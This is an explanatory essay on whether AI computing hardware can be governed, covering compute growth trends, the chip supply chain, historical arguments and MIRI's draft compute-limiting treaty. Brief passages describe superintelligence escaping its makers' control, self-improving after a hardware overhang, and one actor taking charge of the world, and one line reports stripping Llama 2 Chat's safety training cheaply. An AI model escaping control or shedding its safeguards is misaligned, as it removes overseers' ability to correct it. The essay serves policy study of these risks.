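# Can computing power be governed? Hardware trends as an input to AGI

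## Computing power and the other inputs to AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about how much of that work should count and how well a system must do it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive rest largely on growth in the computing power that developers put into their systems and improvement in the methods that turn computing power into ability. If governments could slow or steer the growth of computing power, they could influence when AGI arrives. Whether they can is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on facts about the hardware: what it is, who makes it and how fast the supply is growing.

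Advanced AI systems run on AI chips, processors specialized for doing huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. It was published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. A top Nvidia chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. The largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

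"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Researchers measure the size of a job in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic. They measure a collection of chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses only the chips' specifications, while real performance also depends on memory, software and the links between chips.

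Developers use compute at two stages, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call development and deployment. In development, engineers choose a design and train the model by running it on vast amounts of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Training uses more compute than any other part of building a system. In deployment, the company runs many copies of the finished model to answer users, which the industry calls inference. Both stages now use a lot of compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

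Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI progress, along with algorithms and data. Models learn from data, and algorithms, which include the model's architecture and training method, are the instructions that turn data and compute into a capable model. Skilled people supply and combine all three. Progress can come from any of them, and Sastry and colleagues describe two examples. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, and the extra compute started the present era of AI. In 2017, the inventors of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors but got much more out of them. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without depriving its owner of it, whereas a chip is in one place and only a limited number of people can use it at once.

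### How forecasters break down the growth

Forecasters usually split the compute behind a large model into factors that they can track separately:

*Training compute = spending × price-performance × share of chips and time given to the run*

Spending is the money a developer puts into chips. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that each dollar buys. The last factor is the fraction of the chips used for one training run, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. The product of the three is in FLOP, because dollars × (operations per second per dollar) × seconds = operations.

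Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires. A second line takes account of this:

*Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

If a new method halves the compute needed to reach some level of ability, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

Current growth rates can be put into these formulas. The cost of training the largest models is rising 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That cost covers only the chips and time a run uses, so it already reflects both total spending and the share of chips and time given to the run. Price-performance has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in training compute of about 5.2× a year. The measured trend for leading language models since 2020 is 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The close match is partly luck, since the series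 cover different years and developers of closed models have published little about their training runs since early 2025. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI uses a working estimate of 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×. Effective compute therefore grows about 15× a year, or between 10× and 30× given the range for algorithms.

Rising spending on each training run accounts for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, better algorithms for about two fifths, and better price-performance for a seventh. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. If chips stopped getting cheaper and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, also mostly because developers spent more.

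Part of this growth came from longer training runs, which cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI found three physical causes of the growth in training runs since 2018: the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Length therefore supplied about a third of the growth. A developer who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, eventually overtakes one who started early and is still training. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs longer than about nine months not worthwhile, and that the trend will reach that length around May 2027. Run length has grown more slowly since 2020, at 1.4× a year. Removing even this slower growth would reduce the 5× trend to about 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

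The share of the world's chips that leading AI companies can use also has a ceiling. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If two such companies began with a fifth of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the whole industry's, and the industry's spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that compute cannot keep growing at its present pace unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slowdown may therefore come without any government action, which makes it harder to estimate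 what effect a policy would have.

### Four meanings of governing hardware

Governing AI hardware can have at least four aims. Pursuing each would affect a different part of the formula, and an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the others.

One aim is to slow the growth of price-performance, so that a dollar buys less computation than it otherwise would. Price-performance currently grows by an average of 1.49× a year, with Epoch AI putting the rate between 1.36× and 1.66×, but the growth is uneven. It barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every two and a half years. Part of the gain came from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and they can't get much shorter. Prices also depend on profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that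 a Blackwell B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, and the company's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Competition could therefore raise price-performance considerably without any advance in the technology.

A government could instead try to limit the compute stock, the total capacity of the AI chips installed worldwide. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running in data centers. The stock roughly tripled that year, and Epoch AI put its average growth since 2022 at 3.3× a year. New sales are growing more slowly, at 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of about 6× in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's growth will also slow toward 2.5× a year, which is still very fast. Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents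 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages, about a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

A separate aim is to control who gets the chips, which can leave the total unchanged. The main example is export controls, which require a license to send listed goods to certain countries or users. The United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. The relevant measure here is each country's share of computing power rather than a single growth rate. According to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about a tenth in China.

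Rules can also limit single training runs. Several governments already set training compute thresholds, which attach requirements to models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. Of the hardware quantities, training compute for the leading models is growing fastest, at 5× a year. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The data centers that could host such runs are growing too. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a limit on single runs would leave much of a developer's compute unrestricted. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and a company under a strict cap could keep experimenting and serving customers.

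### From chip design to data center

Whatever its aim, a government must act on some part of the chain of firms that produces and installs the chips. The chain starts with design. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. Most of these companies have no chip factories. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU chips, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders.

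Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines, which can weigh 165 tons each. The main company using them to make AI chips is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most of its plants are in Taiwan, although it is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC is extending its lead in the wider market for contract chipmaking, which includes older and simpler chips. *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*, from Counterpoint Research, puts TSMC's share at 71% in the second quarter of 2025 and 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung next at 6%.

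An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and are the chip's most expensive component. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a single package. Memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. The rest of that silicon went into other products, so AI chipmakers could respond to a limit on fabrication alone by taking over capacity from those products. Both bottlenecks can change. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. In memory, Samsung's share rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter of 2026,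 according to Counterpoint figures reported by the technology news site SamMobile (2026).

Putting finished chips into servers is the least concentrated step in the supply chain. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the servers that contain its chips. A common model holds 72 Blackwell chips in one rack and costs around $3 million.

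Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has about a quarter of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The best-known AI developers often rent their compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so construction sites give some notice of where large amounts of compute will be.

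| Step | Leading firms | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| EUV machines | ASML | All | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of advanced chips | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and most of the rest, second quarter of 2026 | SamMobile |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro and others | No firm estimate | Epoch AI |
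| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Over 70% of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The disputed claim is that nobody can control the growth of this hardware, whereas researchers can at least keep their algorithmic ideas to themselves.

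## The view that hardware progress cannot be controlled but ideas can be withheld

People who hold this view think chips and ideas pose different problems. Chips come from a worldwide industry that will carry on whatever any AI researcher wants. A better training method starts with a few people, who can decide not to tell anyone else. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Chips have countless buyers, and most of them want faster chips for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI.
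2. Governments and companies gain wealth and power from faster chips, so they will keep paying for improvements.
3. No single actor sets the pace. If one company or country holds back, others continue.
4. A new algorithmic insight begins with a small number of people, and they can keep it private.
5. Anyone who wants to delay AGI should therefore take the growth of hardware as given and be careful about what they publish.

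The claims about chips concern price-performance and the total stock. They have little bearing on who gets the chips, since a government that could not slow Nvidia at all could still keep its products out of a particular country. The claims also hold better for some parts of the industry than others. AI chips take up only a small share of the most advanced processor silicon, so buyers of other electronics would keep paying for better fabrication even if AI demand vanished. The claims are weaker for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, because AI is nearly the whole market for them.

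Keeping an idea private delays AGI only if other people don't find the same idea soon afterwards, and the premises also leave out this condition.

### Hardware as an outside trend

Forecasters have taken hardware growth as given since at least the 1980s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. Assuming the existing rate of improvement continued, he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

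The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also asked when hardware would match the processing power of the brain. To show that the trend could continue, he described several ways of printing smaller circuits. Improved optical methods might reach lines 0.13 micrometers wide, x-rays or extreme ultraviolet light could print finer ones, and electron beams would work as a slow, expensive last resort. The obstacles he considered were physical and economic. With so many routes available, it was reasonable to expect one to succeed. Extreme ultraviolet light did, and it left the industry more concentrated, because the most advanced chips now depend on extreme ultraviolet machines from a single company.

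Later forecasts are more elaborate, but most treat hardware in the same way. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines multiplies price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency, each of which grows at a steady rate and eventually levels off. Economists call such quantities exogenous, meaning that nothing within the model changes them.

A stripped-down version shows where the assumption comes in:

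*Years to AGI = log (effective compute needed ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log (yearly growth factor)*

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Effective compute is growing about 15× a year, so reaching that level would take about two and a half years. If secrecy cut algorithmic progress from 3× to 2× a year, growth in effective compute would fall to about 10× a year and the wait would be almost three years. Freezing hardware price-performance would have about the same effect.

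Forecasters judge that hardware progress is fixed and algorithms are a matter of choice before they run the model. The arithmetic doesn't require this, and anyone who disagrees can enter a lower growth rate for hardware. The trend has also changed without any policy, as price-performance later grew more slowly than Moravec had expected.

### Berglas's proposal to limit processors

Berglas (2008), an early writer on AI risk, drew the opposite conclusion about the same two inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, an essay he was still revising in 2012, he argued that ideas were the input that could not be controlled. He wrote that trying to stop people from building intelligent computers was like trying to stop the spread of knowledge, and that once the work was nearly done, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish it. He thought the missing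 ideas might be few because, by his rough calculation, the genes that make human brains more intelligent than chimpanzee brains might contain only about 0.01 megabytes of data.

Chips, on the other hand, require very pure silicon, complex machinery, large investments and big teams of specialists, so nobody can make them in a garage. Berglas therefore wanted to make it illegal to produce faster ones, and he compared this to controlling nuclear fuel. Building a crude atomic bomb is relatively easy once someone has the plutonium, but making the plutonium is much harder.

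He mainly worried that it might already be too late. Desktop computers of the time could understand speech almost as well as people, a task that he thought takes up well over 0.01% of the human brain. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop should then match the whole brain, and engineers could soon build one. So he preferred to make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. A processor running at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory, about the level of a 1990 desktop, would still handle most useful applications. He hoped this would delay AGI by a few decades or perhaps centuries.

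The proposal would have taken powerful computers away from everybody, which is a strong argument against it. Berglas was writing about ordinary processors at a time when AI researchers had no separate class of chip that a government could single out.

Berglas later gave up on the idea. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, reports in a footnote that he no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware "or otherwise prevent AGI from being created", but doesn't give his reasons. His new position is broader than the view in this section, since he doesn't seem to have thought that secrecy would work where chip limits would not.

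People who think hardware cannot be controlled sometimes find support in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, but it judges limits on hardware together with proposals to outlaw AGI, under the heading of relinquishing technology. It rejects the whole group as not viable, arguing that nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI and that no theory suggests this would work in future. It doesn't assess chip factories separately, although it mentions the writer Gwern Branwen's reply that they are few, expensive and easy to regulate. Its argument against giving up a technology permanently also gives little reason to reject slowing it for ten years. Elsewhere, Sotala and Yampolskiy are "generally supportive of regulation", because they regard an arms race to build AGI as one of the worst possible outcomes.

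Some people make a much stronger claim about hardware, that AGI could run on computers millions of people already own. The forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* collects several such guesses. The researcher Steven Byrnes thought one high-end gaming card and 16 gigabytes of memory would probably be enough, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested a home computer from 1995. If they are right, no realistic limit on chips could rule out AGI forever. But these guesses are about what it would take to run a very efficient program after somebody had written it. Developers today use tens of thousands of specialized chips to find out how to build their systems, so a limit could still slow them down.

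### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) tentatively concluded that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable. The book is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and the danger that its makers would be unable to control it.

The simplest reason is that faster computers bring machine intelligence sooner and leave researchers less time to learn how to control it. Hardware can also substitute for skill. With enough computing power, people can build a capable system by brute force, trying huge numbers of options and keeping what works, without understanding the result very well. Bostrom thought such systems might be harder to control.

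He also worried about what he called a hardware overhang. If chips improve quickly, programmers have less time to make full use of each generation, so whoever finds the right program is likely to have far more computing power than it needs. Progress could then be very fast, leaving people less chance to react. The system would be harder to contain because it could improve itself using relatively few processors. Small projects could also compete with large ones, which might be bad if the large ones are more careful.

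Bostrom also saw reasons to favor faster hardware progress. A sudden transition might leave one decision-making body in charge of the world, which would avoid some conflicts between rival powers. An earlier superintelligence could also protect people from other catastrophes. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, reports further objections from Kenzi Amodei. She questioned Bostrom's suggestion that existing hardware was already good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate, since people in earlier centuries could have said the same about their machines. She also argued that the absence of visible alien civilizations is a reason to worry more about dangers other than AI, because a runaway AI spreading through space ought to be visible too. These objections concern whether slower hardware progress is desirable rather than whether anyone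 could bring it about.

Bostrom wrote only that "it seems difficult to have much leverage on the rate of hardware advancement", and concluded that efforts to improve the outcome should probably focus on other things. He gave no argument for this, and immediately added that people might later discover a way to influence hardware, which was one reason to work out whether faster hardware progress was good or bad. He did not recommend secrecy about algorithms, so he is a source for a cautious form of the premise about hardware but not for the whole argument.

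Earlier in the same chapter, Bostrom rejected the more general claim that blocking research is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology. That claim would have made the premise much stronger. He pointed out that scientists often make it, but almost never when a government offers to increase their funding. Even if every important technology does arrive eventually, policy can affect when it arrives, who develops it and under what conditions. This applies to chips too. A government that subsidizes chip research presumably expects the money to speed it up, and Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* lists withholding such subsidies among the ways to slow it down.

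### MIRI's decision to keep results private

MIRI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI safe, put into practice the idea that research can be withheld. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* announced a decision "to default to nondisclosure on new results". Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that the team would not release the technical details of its new research any time soon.

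The new research included a search for alternatives to gradient descent, the standard method of training AI by making many small adjustments to its weights. Soares wanted methods that would be just as widely applicable but easier to understand and to direct toward chosen goals. Like Bostrom, he most feared AGI that relied on brute force and that nobody could interpret. A group might hesitate to publish such methods because they could also help people who only wanted more capable systems.

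Before 2018, MIRI was cautious but normally published its results. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that the staff tried to make sure a result called logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, even though it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Under the new policy, MIRI withheld results by default but still made exceptions. Soares, for example, mentioned a forthcoming paper on one of his own results.

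MIRI's decision is good evidence that a group can choose to withhold its work, since MIRI needed no law or agreement with anyone else to do so. It is much weaker evidence that withholding delays AGI. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in the research, and he said the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. A small institute working far from the mainstream could keep all its results private without the large AI companies noticing any difference.

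### Controllable by whom?

Whether hardware or ideas are easier to control depends on who is trying. MIRI could decide whether to publish its own results but had no control over a chip factory in Taiwan, so it was realistic for a group in its position to take hardware as given.

A government with part of the chip supply chain on its territory can control hardware more easily than ideas. It can license exports, fund factories or refuse to, and send inspectors to large data centers. Keep the Future Human, a website that argues for strict control of advanced AI, points out that software crosses borders easily, while AI hardware is scarce and easy to count. Governments can also try to restrict research. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe proposals for review boards with the power to ban AGI projects, and for a treaty that would include oversight of scientific publications. But officials would have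 to decide which work counted as AGI research, and there is no clear line between it and the rest of AI.

Large AI companies have some influence over both hardware progress and the spread of ideas. Google designs its own chips and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so it could slow some hardware growth, and it can keep its research private. But if it ordered fewer chips, it would lose business, and competitors could take the manufacturing capacity it gave up. The premise that others will continue therefore holds quite well for a single company. It is weaker for a government that can bind all the companies in its territory, and weaker still for several governments acting together.

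This makes the later positions of MIRI's leaders easier to understand. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs and for the shutdown of all large clusters of AI chips, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. By 2024, MIRI was turning toward policy and outreach, and readers of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change.

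Yudkowsky and Soares went further on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They also want to ban research, partly because they don't expect AI to always need enormous computing power. Keeping their own work private in 2018 was consistent with later asking governments to restrict chips, since only governments could impose that restriction, but to ask for it they must think that someone can control hardware.

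Researchers can withhold an insight only until they publish it, and afterwards nobody can recall every copy. The inventors of the transformer could have kept it to themselves in 2017, at least for a while, but no one can make it secret now. A chip is still a physical object after its sale, so an inspector can find it or a government can seize it. Secrecy can slow the future growth of algorithmic efficiency, but it can't undo the gains developers already have from published work.

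## The view that computing power is the easiest input to control

Those who hold the opposite view argue that if a handful of plants make all the world's advanced chips, a government that can influence those plants can influence how much computing power everyone gets. Gwern made an early, detailed version of this case in *Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay he later updated. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation.

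### Gwern's argument from the cost of factories

The argument has four steps:

1. The pace of Moore's law affects what software people can create, including AI.
2. A small number of factories make the world's advanced chips.
3. Those factories are vulnerable to governments, though not to small groups such as terrorists.
4. Governments can therefore change the pace of Moore's law by acting on the factories.

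Gwern was thinking more about brain emulation, which means copying a mind by simulating a brain in detail, than about AGI. He cited estimates that emulation would take between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴³ operations per second, while an AGI written from scratch might need far less if somebody found efficient algorithms. Slower chips would therefore make AGI more likely to arrive before emulation. Developers have since built their most capable systems with enormous amounts of compute, so the first step now applies to AGI much better than it seemed to in 2012.

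For the second step, Gwern collected the prices of chip factories. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. TSMC's Fab 15 had an estimated cost of more than $9.3 billion in 2012, and the company was preparing another factory at a projected $26 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Few companies can afford this. Twenty manufacturers made chips at the old 130-nanometer generation, but only five had reached 20 to 22 nanometers. Gwern thought a leading factory might cost $100 billion sometime in the 2020s or 2030s, which now looks too high for the 2020s. A figure he added later for TSMC's 2028 generation is a little over $32 billion.

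Gwern argued that giant chip factories save too much money for companies to simply switch to small ones if governments regulated the giants. Manufacturers get better and cheaper as they produce more, and a small plant would have to spread huge fixed costs over few chips. Moving to a country with low wages wouldn't help much either, since labor made up less than 10% of costs in the newer plants. If companies did switch to small factories, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, which is what the regulator wanted. This argument is good if the aim is to slow gains in price-performance, but weaker if the aim is to keep chips from a particular country, because a government may be willing to pay far more than a business would.

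Gwern also argued against taking Moore's law as given. The trend had lasted more than 60 years, but nobody had seriously tried to slow it in that time. Governments had subsidized chip research heavily, and the main chipmaking countries had avoided major wars. Its record is therefore little evidence of how it would hold up against determined opposition.

Gwern looked to accidents for evidence on whether opposition would succeed. In 2010, a voltage dip lasting less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. In October 2011, floods hit the center of Thailand's hard-drive industry, which made about a quarter of the world's drives. Storage had been halving in price every year, but after the floods the cheapest drives roughly doubled in price, and Gwern estimated that progress had been set back by two years. He didn't expect a quick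 catch-up, but even his forecasts of the recovery were too optimistic. The floods may not have been the only cause, since the hard-drive industry was also merging into three companies and many customers were switching to tablets.

Gwern was much less confident that governments would act. All the leading chip factories in 2012 were within reach of American military power, but a Chinese chip designer expected his country to catch up by about 2031. Gwern thought there was only a remote chance that China would join a plan to slow chip progress, because its government depended on economic growth and distrusted international agreements. He didn't argue that anyone should slow Moore's law, and warned that delaying economic growth leads to deaths. He found some hope in the history of nuclear weapons, whose spread people had once thought inevitable. By his count, only eight countries had them 67 years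 after Hiroshima.

### Four properties of compute

By 2024, AI had its own specialized chips and enormous data centers, so Sastry and colleagues could propose regulating AI through the supply, location or use of those chips without slowing the whole computer industry. This approach is now called compute governance. They argued that compute is the easiest input to AI to regulate, whatever the regulation is for, because of four properties.

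Large amounts of computing power can be detected. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data center can cover several football fields. By contrast, a researcher can work on an algorithm without anything a satellite could photograph. But finding a data center doesn't reveal which models are inside it, or whether it does AI work at all, since most large ones do other things.

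Computing power is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it. Anyone who wants to run a program on a chip must have the chip or rent it, and whoever has it can disconnect an unwelcome user. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Thieves can also copy a company's unpublished data and algorithms.

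Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how many operations per second each one performs, so they can write rules with numerical thresholds. Talent is much harder to measure. Counts of scientific citations, for example, favor older researchers and vary between fields.

Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, and new ones cannot quickly replace them. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. AI chips are also easy to separate from other chips, so rules for them could leave phones and laptops alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. In 2025, AI chips still used only a small share of the most advanced processor silicon.

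Sastry and colleagues rated each input on the four properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

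The ratings are judgments, and the high ones for compute apply to large clusters, not individual gaming cards. The paper quotes Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who drew the opposite conclusion about AI as a whole. They argued that inspectors could count nuclear weapons because the weapons were physical objects, while AI is digital and its main advances happen in people's minds. The last column partly supports them. Once a model exists, people can copy it and run it on a few dozen chips, so controls on hardware have far more effect before training than afterwards.

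### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this kind of control. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report very large clusters and notify the government before the biggest training runs. Governments could go further and keep an international registry of AI chips, with an identifier on each one.

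Allocation means deciding who gets compute and for what. Governments can subsidize it for university researchers or for defenses against cyberattacks, and they can deny it to rivals. They could also change the overall pace of AI by limiting how many AI chips companies may produce each year. The paper lists serious drawbacks to such a quota: prices would rise, chipmakers might fight it, and investors would put less money into factories. A quota alone would not let a government choose who got the remaining chips, although high prices would shut some buyers out.

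Enforcement means using chips to make people follow rules. A cloud company could refuse service to a developer that had not passed a safety audit. More speculatively, engineers could design chips that communicate quickly only with a fixed group of others, so that nobody could link them into a huge cluster. Large training runs could also require digital approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one authorized person to unlock them.

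Most of these ideas are sketches, and the authors disagree about which would be desirable. They concede that governments could abuse them to spy on people or concentrate power. Countries that lose access to chips have reason to smuggle them or build a separate chip industry, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware gradually weaken any fixed limit.

Some dangerous systems might also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

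For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and reserving advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. Risky abilities will gradually become achievable on the exempted computers, so they propose using the large, regulated clusters to develop defenses before that happens.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

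The most far-reaching scheme built on this view is a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades, so they want to prevent anyone from building it until then. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the scheme works mainly through hardware because software is harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through several bottlenecks.

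The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto. A new technical body would run it from day to day. The main numbers, which the authors describe as best guesses, are:

| Rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Training runs need reporting and approval | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP |
| Ban on training new models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
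| Chips must be in a registered, monitored site | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Deadline for registering and moving chips | 120 days |
| Updates to the register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving AI chips | At least 14 days |

These limits on training compute are far below current practice. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the limit for a new model. Even DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded it, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set a stricter limit on further training because developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, but a treaty can forbid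 large improvements to them. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The cluster limit is a compromise, because a lower limit would slow banned training further but smaller clusters are harder to find. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit arithmetic, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the training ban, but only very slowly.

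Tracking would start in the factories, including those that make high-bandwidth memory, and continue until each new AI chip reached a monitored site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also jointly cap annual production, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

Member countries could normally buy chips from each other, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, and even a sale between members would need the consent of both leading powers. Scher and colleagues say the rules differ because AI chips typically last a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

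### One cluster under the rules

Suppose a company has 100 H100s, worth about $3 million, in its office building. The company must declare them because it has more than 16. Its government has 120 days from the start of the agreement to add the chips to the international register, with their location, type, number and connections, and serial numbers where it can get them.

The agreement forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid the limit, so the company can't divide its chips among seven buildings. Scher and colleagues would let data centers with more than 10,000 chips stay where they are if inspectors could secure them, but they expect clusters of fewer than 1,000 to move. The company therefore moves its chips to a larger monitored site, where it still owns them and uses them over the internet, much like a cloud service.

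The company can run existing models for its customers, as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are doing nothing else. It can also train a small model without asking anyone's permission, using 5 × 10²¹ FLOP over about 14 hours.

A training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about six days, needs permission. The company must hand over its code, let officials examine its data under supervision, and estimate how much compute the run will use. An American and a Chinese inspector must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The inspectors also check that the run uses only training methods from an approved list. If the model begins to show worrying abilities, officials can order a pause.

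The company would reach the 10²³ limit after about 12 days of further training on an existing model. Training a new model past 10²⁴ would take about 117 days, and no ordinary approval would allow it. The agreement counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Inspectors would also need to find hidden clusters and check what the registered ones are doing, which is a separate problem.

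### Why the agreement also restricts research

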